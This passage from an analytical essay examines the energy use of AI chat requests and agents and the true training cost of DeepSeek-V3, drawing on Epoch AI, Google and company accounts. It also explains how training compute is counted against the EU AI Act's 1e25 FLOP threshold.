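Epoch AI rounded this to 10%, and rounding up is reasonable. Sellers have other costs and may make a profit, so their chips probably do more work per dollar than the price implies. The 6% is also a share of the 8-bit speed, while the energy calculation uses the 16-bit speed, which is half as high and would make the share about 13%. The check supports 10% as a rough figure for companies that sell access to open models, though OpenAI's utilisation could be different.

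Most of the tenfold gap between 3 Wh and 0.3 Wh comes from the assumed length of answers. The older calculation assumed 2,000 tokens per answer, four times as many as Epoch AI's, and 175 billion parameters instead of 100 billion, which together account for a factor of 7. The remaining factor of about 1.4 is the net effect of the other differences, including an older and less efficient chip, the assumption that it ran at full power, and 4,000 tokens of input per request.

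### What Google measured

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, published Google's measurement in August 2025. They recorded the power that the machines behind the Gemini app drew, tracked how long each machine was working or idle, and divided the energy by the number of requests. The median text request in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh:

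| Where the energy goes | All sites, Wh | Most efficient sites, Wh |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in use | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Earlier studies often used a narrower measurement boundary (the list of what a figure counts and leaves out). Many counted little besides the AI chips, and some measured unusually busy machines. To imitate this approach, Elsworth and colleagues counted only the chips in use at the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres and got 0.10 Wh.

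The full figure of 0.24 Wh is 2.4 times the 0.10 Wh counted for the chips alone at only some sites. Including all sites raises the chips' energy to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.4, and counting the rest of the system multiplies that by a further 1.7.

Fixed energy use does not explain the whole gap. The clearest example is the idle machines that Google keeps ready for surges in demand and breakdowns, and they account for only 0.02 Wh of the 0.14 Wh difference.

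*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, multiplies chip-only figures by the same 1.7 to make them comparable with others. For Google's 0.10 Wh, this gives 0.17 Wh, still 28% below the full figure. The multiplier adjusts for what a study counted but cannot correct for how busy its machines were.

Google's "median" is the average for one model rather than the median of individual requests. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per request for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle request. The figure would stay the same if the most demanding models used twice as much energy. It also leaves out training, users' devices and the internet connection.

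By this measure, energy per request had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Part of the fall may reflect a switch to smaller models. The early estimate of 3 Wh therefore seems less unreasonable for its time, although it was for another company's chatbot. A roughly correct estimate of energy per request can become ten times too high within a year.

OpenAI has published less. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, but he did not say what the figure includes. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton asks which model the figure covers, whether a query is one exchange or a whole conversation, and whether cooling is included.

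Even so, Bahi finds that five estimates for standard chatbots, including Google's and OpenAI's, all lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a Microsoft team (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) calculates a median of 0.31 Wh, with the middle half of their results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The estimates agree well, but some share inputs. For example, Epoch AI and the Microsoft team both assumed H100 chips.

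### Where proportional scaling fails

Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh is for a short typed question. It estimated about 2.5 Wh for a request with 10,000 tokens of input, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000 tokens. In these estimates, energy use grows faster than input length, since a proportional increase from 2.5 Wh would give only 25 Wh for 100,000 tokens.

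The difference comes from attention, because doubling the input quadruples the computation needed to relate its tokens to one another. Developers can reduce this computation with better methods, and Epoch AI thinks Google almost certainly has, since Google's models accept inputs of a million tokens or more.

The model processes a long input once and stores the result, so the energy per message depends on how the conversation continues. If someone uploads a 100,000-token document and asks 20 questions about it, the conversation uses about 46 Wh, or 2.3 Wh per question.

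Energy use is closer to proportional to a request's length when the extra length comes from the model's output. Oviedo and colleagues estimated that requests 15 times as long as usual take 13 times as much energy. The model and its settings also affect energy use. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 Wh for GPT-5 with 10,000 tokens of input and a high level of reasoning, more than 13 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o with an input of the same length.

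The energy used per request also depends on how many people are using the machine. In 2022, researchers measured about 4 Wh per request for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Their machines received 558 requests an hour and processed them one at a time. Commercial services process many requests together, which is much more efficient because the chip can read the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch.

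The BLOOM machines used 4 Wh per request and drew about 2.2 kilowatts on average. With half as many requests and nearly the same power, they would have used close to 8 Wh per request, even though each answer took the same computation.

Training and research use a much larger, fixed amount of energy, which most per-request figures leave out. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide that Epoch AI updated in July 2026, Ostrovsky (2026) gives a figure of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Ostrovsky doesn't state how large that share is, so the rise from 0.3 to 0.6 Wh isn't evidence that answering a message now takes more energy.

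Each message's share of the training energy also depends on how many messages the model answers. Epoch AI says that training models comparable to GPT-4o used 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 50 gigawatt-hours. Spread over nine months at a billion messages a day, this adds about 0.18 Wh per message. Experiments and other research would add more.

### Agents

An AI agent calls a model many times to complete a task, so a single instruction can use far more energy than a chat message. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyses eight weeks of his own logs. He typed 1,138 instructions into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which made more than 14,000 model calls and processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used about 170 kilowatt-hours, or 150 Wh per instruction, with a range of 60 to 290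 Wh.

The logs record the tokens exactly, but Hausfather had to estimate the energy per token. About 96% of the tokens were text that the agent had processed at an earlier step and was reading again. Rereading takes less energy than reading new text because the computer has stored the intermediate results.

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated energy per token by working back from figures for chat requests. Bahi's database lists his rates, which give the following for Hausfather's logs:

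| Type of token | Number | Wh per million | Total, kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread text | 3.07 billion | 39 | 120 |
| New input | 115 million | 390 | 45 |
| Output | 13 million | 1,950 | 25 |

The total is 190 kilowatt-hours, close to Hausfather's estimate. Almost two thirds of it comes from rereading, and no company discloses how much energy that uses. Hausfather assumed that rereading text takes between 1% and 25% of the energy needed to process it as new input. Over that range, the total goes from about 80 to 370 kilowatt-hours. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one of Hausfather's three methods used Couch's rates, which draw on Epoch AI's work.

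Researchers have metered agents that run on local machines. *AgentStop* (2026) found that a small coding agent used about 3 Wh per failed task, nearly nine times as much as a web question-answering agent used per failed question. A coding task could take 50 to 60 model calls. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), twelve attempts at engineering tasks used 42 to 102 Wh each, with a median of 79 Wh. The device drew only 25 to 34 watts, but the attempts lasted for hours.

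These measurements confirm that an agent can use tens of watt-hours on a task, but they are a poor guide to the energy use of commercial services, which run larger models and share each chip among many users. Bahi found no published measurements of the leading companies' agents.

Measuring agents' energy use also requires a different boundary, because agents use other software, wait for it to finish, and sometimes fail. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) adds up the energy of every attempt, including tool use and waiting time, and divides it by the number of completed tasks. If each attempt uses 79 Wh and half succeed, the energy per completed task is 158 Wh.

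Using several agents usually increases energy use. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared different arrangements across 15 combinations of task and hardware. Asking the model directly used the least energy in 11 of them, and a team of four agents used the least in none.

### From one request to the total

A forecaster can test whether the energy per request explains AI's total power use by multiplying it by the number of requests. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The number of weekly users has since grown from 700 million to about a billion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* adds that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. Five billion messages a day is therefore a reasonable guess for mid-2026:

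5 billion × 0.3 Wh ÷ 24 hours ≈ 63 megawatts

Ostrovsky estimates that all AI computing in mid-2026 uses tens of gigawatts. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, 31% of it for AI servers. The AI servers' share averages 20 gigawatts, about 300 times the result for ChatGPT messages. Dividing 20 gigawatts among five billion messages a day would give 96 watt-hours per message.

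Adding other chatbots would not close the gap. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) made a more generous calculation in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, with 10 billion requests a day at 1 Wh each. That comes to about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.4 gigawatts, 2% of 20 gigawatts.

One problem with the multiplication is that it uses the energy of a typical request, but the total depends on the mean. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled a mixture of tasks from ordinary chat to difficult problem solving. The median request used 0.297 Wh, but the mean was 0.797 Wh because the most demanding 10% of requests accounted for 58% of the energy.

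People also don't see all the requests that their use of AI creates. Garland and Heneghan estimated the energy used by a university in 2026, including the extra model calls that agents and other software make. Their total was about 3.4 times the result of multiplying a typical energy figure per message by the number of visible messages. In their scenario for 2030, which has much heavier use of agents, it was about 15 times as high. They chose the mixture of tasks themselves, so these factors are illustrations rather than measurements.

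Oviedo and colleagues' model also shows that a minority of long requests can greatly increase total energy use. In the model, a billion requests a day take 0.7 gigawatt-hours, more than twice what the median request implies. If 10% of the requests are long, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

Agents have a larger effect. If 1% of the five billion messages were instructions to agents at 150 Wh each, the mean would rise from 0.3 to 1.8 Wh and the total power to about 370 megawatts. But reaching 20 gigawatts this way would take 3.2 billion such instructions a day, more than the number of messages people sent to ChatGPT each day in mid-2025.

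Much of the remaining power probably goes to training, research, video generation, and AI built into search engines and other software. The IEA notes that no company that publishes per-request figures has said how it expects to divide its planned capacity among such uses.

Total energy use can also rise while the energy per request falls. Google's figure fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, while the electricity consumption of AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Lower energy use per request can encourage people to make more requests and to use AI for more demanding tasks. The IEA therefore has good reason to base its forecast of data centre electricity use on server shipments instead of request counts.

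## Company accounts: the cost of training a model

Google could measure the energy per request by metering its own machines. The closest equivalent for the cost of training is a developer's own account of a training run, and few developers publish one. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in December 2024 for its language model DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's size, the amount of training text, the type of chip and the hours the chips ran, which is enough to calculate the computation in two ways.

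### One run, counted twice

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of 6 gives:

6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

This main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which have a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The second count matches the first if utilisation was about 35%:

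2.664e6 hours × 3,600 × 9.89e14 FLOP/s × 35% ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

The counts match by construction, because the 35% comes from dividing the first count by what the chips could have done at full speed. The useful check is that 35% is believable, since it falls within the usual 30 to 50% for large runs.

DeepSeek, however, did most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers and kept higher precision for sensitive steps such as attention. Epoch AI assumed a version of the H800 with an 8-bit peak of 1.5e15 FLOP/s, which makes utilisation about 23%. If 8-bit arithmetic runs at twice the 16-bit speed, as DeepSeek says it does in theory, utilisation is 17%. All three percentages describe the same run, so a utilisation figure means little without the peak speed used to calculate it.

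Epoch AI considers 23% unspectacular and attributes it to the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts, most of them on different chips. Sending the data to the experts only once per layer, in the forward pass, would have taken about 11 days at the speed of the network between servers. Training needs several such transfers. DeepSeek's engineers avoided much of this delay by computing and communicating at the same time.

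Even at 100% of the doubled 8-bit speed, 3.3e24 FLOP takes about 460,000 chip-hours, so the double count would have ruled out a claim of 200,000. The check is much weaker against the accusation people actually made, that DeepSeek had used more computing than it admitted. If the true number of hours were twice the reported one, utilisation would be 17% of the 16-bit speed, still inside the range of 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu consider likely. The check shows that the reported hours were enough to train such a model, but it can't show that DeepSeek used no more.

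Both counts also rely on DeepSeek's own figures. Outsiders can verify the number of parameters because anyone can download the model, and Epoch AI calculated from its configuration file that the experts hold about 653 billion of them. Outsiders can't verify the 14.8 trillion tokens this way, but Epoch AI found that number normal for a model this size and saw no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

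*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tried to predict the run without using the reported amount of data. It multiplied all 671 billion parameters by 20 tokens each to get 13.4 trillion tokens, and from that estimated 2.9e24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours. The agreement is impressive but partly lucky, because using 20 tokens per active parameter would have given only 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of what DeepSeek used.

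### From chip-hours to dollars

DeepSeek converted the hours into money at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training, including reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The four digits in $5.576 million come from the number of hours, which was multiplied by a round hourly price. At the hourly prices Denain and Wu consider likely, $1.50 to $3.00, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. The scaling-law prediction had nearly the right number of hours but a cost of only $2.9 million, because it used a price of about $1.16 an hour.

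DeepSeek stated in the next sentence of its report that the total covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, methods and data.

### How the label came off

Few people repeated the label along with the figure. An early commentary, Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, warned readers against taking about $5 million as the cost of a leading model and described the "cited numbers" as not yet true. A reader pointed out that DeepSeek had stated the exclusion itself. The commentary's author, who develops open models at the research institute Ai2, then added a note explaining that his complaint was mostly about the public reaction.

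That reaction grew after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. In *DeepSeek Debates*, published by SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) described a week of frenzy whose main headline was a training cost of "$6M". Many people concluded that AI companies needed far fewer chips than they had planned, which would be bad for Nvidia. Patel and colleagues thought the opposite was closer to the truth, because demand for the new models was already affecting the price of H100 and H200 chips.

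The conclusion about chips also assumed that a cheap final run means cheap development, although DeepSeek had said that its figure excluded other development costs. It further assumed that companies respond to lower costs by spending less, but they may instead train larger models, as Patel and colleagues expected.

Academic papers repeated the figure too. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares an "estimated cost" of $5.6 million with $50–100 million for GPT-4, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million with about $100 million for GPT-4o. Neither comparison mentions the exclusion or establishes that the figures for OpenAI's models cover the same costs. Comparing chip-hours is safer. Interconnects notes that Meta's Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many as V3, on chips with the same arithmetic speed. DeepSeek did train V3 efficiently,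 even though $5.6 million was not the cost of developing it.

The source of the $5.6 million figure has also been misreported. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a system for testing AI research assistants, includes an example in which an AI fact-checker examined the statement that V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours. The checker correctly found that this was a thousand times too high. On DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, training would have taken 155 years. But the checker also called the $5.6 million a community estimate that was not in DeepSeek's paper, when the paper gives it in a table. The human reviewer marked the checker's verdict as correct.

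### $1.6 billion and $294,000

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. The server estimate is nearly 300 times the $5.6 million figure for training V3, but the two figures cover different things. The larger one is the price of some 50,000 chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. The two firms use the chips for trading, research and serving users as well as for training. Training V3 occupied 2,048 chips, about 4% of the fleet, for less than two months.

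The two figures can be put on the same footing. Suppose the servers last four years, the $944 million covers the same period, and the chips are never idle:

($1.6 billion + $0.944 billion) ÷ (50,000 chips × 35,000 hours) ≈ $1.45 per chip-hour

At that rate, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours cost about $4 million. If the chips sat idle half the time, the cost would be $8 million. DeepSeek's assumed rent gives $5.6 million, which is between the two, so someone who accepts the $1.6 billion has no reason to reject it. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline wrong because readers mistook one part of the cost for the total.

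DeepSeek later reported an even smaller training cost for R1, $294,000, which is 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. This covers only the step from the base model, V3, to R1. Including the cost of training V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, twenty times as much. DeepSeek also used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the published cost of V3 doesn't include training that model.

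The R1 figure also allows a rare test of an outside estimate. In January 2025, before DeepSeek had disclosed it, Epoch AI estimated the computation for the first round of reinforcement learning:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6e23 FLOP

The factor is 8 instead of the usual 6 because V3's form of attention makes generating text take more compute. Epoch AI took the numbers of questions per step and answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the largest uncertainty. It put the total cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million, which it thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. The estimate was 3.4 times DeepSeek's figure.

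### How much research surrounds a final run

Interconnects guessed that the experiments for V3's main training alone used two to four times as much computation as the reported run. Developers test ideas on small models before training a large one, and published totals leave out most of these tests. Researchers at Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a method for the Tülu 3 models.

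Denain and Wu have better evidence, from company accounts. They estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. That means the companies spent between $3.40 and $9.40 on other research computing for every dollar they spent on final runs. If DeepSeek divided its spending similarly, it spent between $25 million and $58 million in total on research computing for V3. This range is rough because the shares cover all the models a company released in about a year, and some of the research will benefit later models.

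The total spending figures for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs themselves, taking each model's FLOP mostly from Epoch AI's database and converting it into dollars using a utilisation rate and a price per chip-hour. Because companies pay for computing months before a model appears, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later.

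Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random inputs. Each time, they drew one utilisation and one price and applied them to every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. Together, the two inputs make the cost of one model uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. If ten equally expensive models each had their own draws, high and low values would mostly cancel, and the total would appear uncertain by a factor of only 1.15. With shared draws the factor stays at 1.5, which is correct if chips were more expensive than assumed for every model. If utilisation varies from model to model, their range for the total is somewhat too wide.

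The estimate also depends on the utilisation assumed for reinforcement learning, which the article's main text gives as 5 to 20% and its appendix as 1 to 10%. The midpoints differ by a factor of about three, and so would the estimated cost of that stage.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, the lower bound discussed earlier, but the total still includes research on video. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used 32.7% of research computing, removing that from the total would raise the share for the remaining models to about 18%.

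These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs make up a larger share of the computation, because experiments use chips less efficiently: chips sit idle between trials, and jobs fail. If final runs account for 10% of the spending and other research uses chips half as efficiently, final runs account for 18% of the computation.

### What the newer accounts add

Computing for research is itself only part of a company's costs. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-exchange documents for the other two:

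| Expense | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing to serve users | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |

Combined with Denain and Wu's shares, these figures suggest that final runs make up roughly a tenth of all expenses at MiniMax and 7% at Z.ai. However, Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research computing at $141 million over twelve months, while the figure in this table is $142 million over nine of the same months, so either the two analyses count slightly different things or one of them contains an error.

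Denain and Wu hoped further stock-market listings would bring better data. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), that expense had been $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. Sacra, an investment research firm, gives $18.808 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.381 billion a year earlier, and notes that the expense includes more than the cost of serving customers. These totals therefore can't be used to calculate a new share for final runs, or even for research.

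The filing can be used to check the older estimate. Epoch AI's two computing figures for Anthropic add up to $6.8 billion for 2025. Subtracting the $4.381 billion for the first nine months leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, a plausible increase from about $2 billion in the third. So the press reports seem to have had the total about right.

The split between research and customers has changed since then. In 2025, serving users cost Anthropic about 60% of its revenue. The same percentage of the $16.3 billion it earned in the first half of 2026 would be $9.8 billion, which is more than its entire computing and infrastructure expense.

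### When research belongs in the forecast

Whether a forecast should include research spending depends on whose costs are being estimated. The first company to build a new kind of model pays for the ideas that fail as well as the one that works. A forecast of when anyone will reach some ability should therefore include research, because counting only the cost of the final training run gives a date that is too early. A forecast of how many companies could build the same kind of model two years later should include much less research spending.

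Denain and Wu describe how followers save money by reading publications, hearing rumours, studying how a leading model behaves or training on its output. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough. Interconnects expected many teams to reproduce OpenAI's first reasoning models for a tenth of the original cost, and expected the real cost of training a model as good as V3 to fall to about $5.5 million within a few years. It argued that this figure would have been true at face value if DeepSeek had published its data and code along with the model.

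If followers save on research, final training runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai does not fit, since its final runs take a share close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because they have only three companies and wide error ranges. Still, the Z.ai result is a reason not to assume that a follower's research is free. A company that copies a method has to make it work on its own chips and data, and usually wants to improve the method too.

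DeepSeek built on other developers' work but also introduced methods of its own. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months developing its form of attention, which greatly reduces the memory a model needs to answer requests. DeepSeek first used this method in V2, the model before V3, so part of the research behind V3 was already paid for. A forecaster who included that part in V3's cost would count it twice when adding up the costs of the company's models.

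A reasonable estimate for V3 is $5.6 million for a developer who could copy it perfectly, and $25 million to $58 million for the computing needed to develop the original. Neither figure includes salaries. Interconnects counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and estimated that DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million a year.

### Legal thresholds

Some legal obligations depend on how much computation was used to train a model, so companies have to estimate it whether or not they publish the estimate. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count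 training computation. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

A developer may use either of the two methods applied to V3 above. It must document its assumptions, and the estimate must, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30%. The developer must make the estimate before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

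An operation counts the same whatever its precision, so V3's 8-bit multiplications count in full. But the utilisation must be measured against the same peak speed that is used in the calculation. Combining 35% with the 8-bit peak of 1.5e15 would give 5e24 FLOP for V3, which is about 50% too high. Misusing the rule of 6 can cause a larger error. The guidelines state the rule in terms of total parameters because they give it for dense models, in which every parameter is active. Applied to V3's 671 billion total parameters, it gives 6e25 FLOP, which is six times the threshold, while the correct count is a third of the threshold.

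The measurement boundary differs from that of a cost forecast. As a general rule, developers should include all computation that contributes to the model's abilities:

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| Main training and later fine-tuning | Exploratory research that only teaches the researchers something |
| Generating private training data, including samples the developer discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
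| Training earlier models whose parameters went into this one | Training a "parent" model whose output this one learned from |
| Further training by the same developer after release | Safety tests and other evaluations |

This count would exclude most of the research spending in Denain and Wu's accounts. That is reasonable for a rule meant to identify powerful models, since failed experiments don't make a model more capable. Excluding parent models is harder to defend on those grounds, because a small model can inherit abilities from a large one while most of the computation that produced them goes uncounted.

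If the lower bound on a model's training compute is above the 1e25 FLOP threshold, an outsider can conclude that the model exceeds it. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5e26 FLOP, and even if that were 31 times too high, the model would still be above the threshold. If the lower bound is below the threshold, the model could be on either side. The central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1e25 FLOP, but given the uncertainty Epoch AI attaches to that figure, the chance that the true value exceeds 1e25 is only about 64%.

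Showing that a model is below the threshold of 1e25 FLOP requires an upper bound on its training compute. All of V3's reported chip-hours come to about 3.4e24 FLOP, but this excludes the compute other models used to generate private data for it. That compute would have brought the total to 1e25 only if a model of V3's size had generated about 90 trillion tokens, six times as many as V3 was trained on. Adding Epoch AI's estimate for R1's reinforcement learning to the reported compute gives 4e24 FLOP. V3 was therefore almost certainly below the threshold.

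A developer closer to the threshold can't be as sure that it is below it. With a permitted error of 30%, the true value behind an estimate of 8e24 FLOP could be 1.04e25, which is above the threshold. Under the guidelines, the developer doesn't have to notify in that case, but it should keep monitoring its computation while it works on the model.
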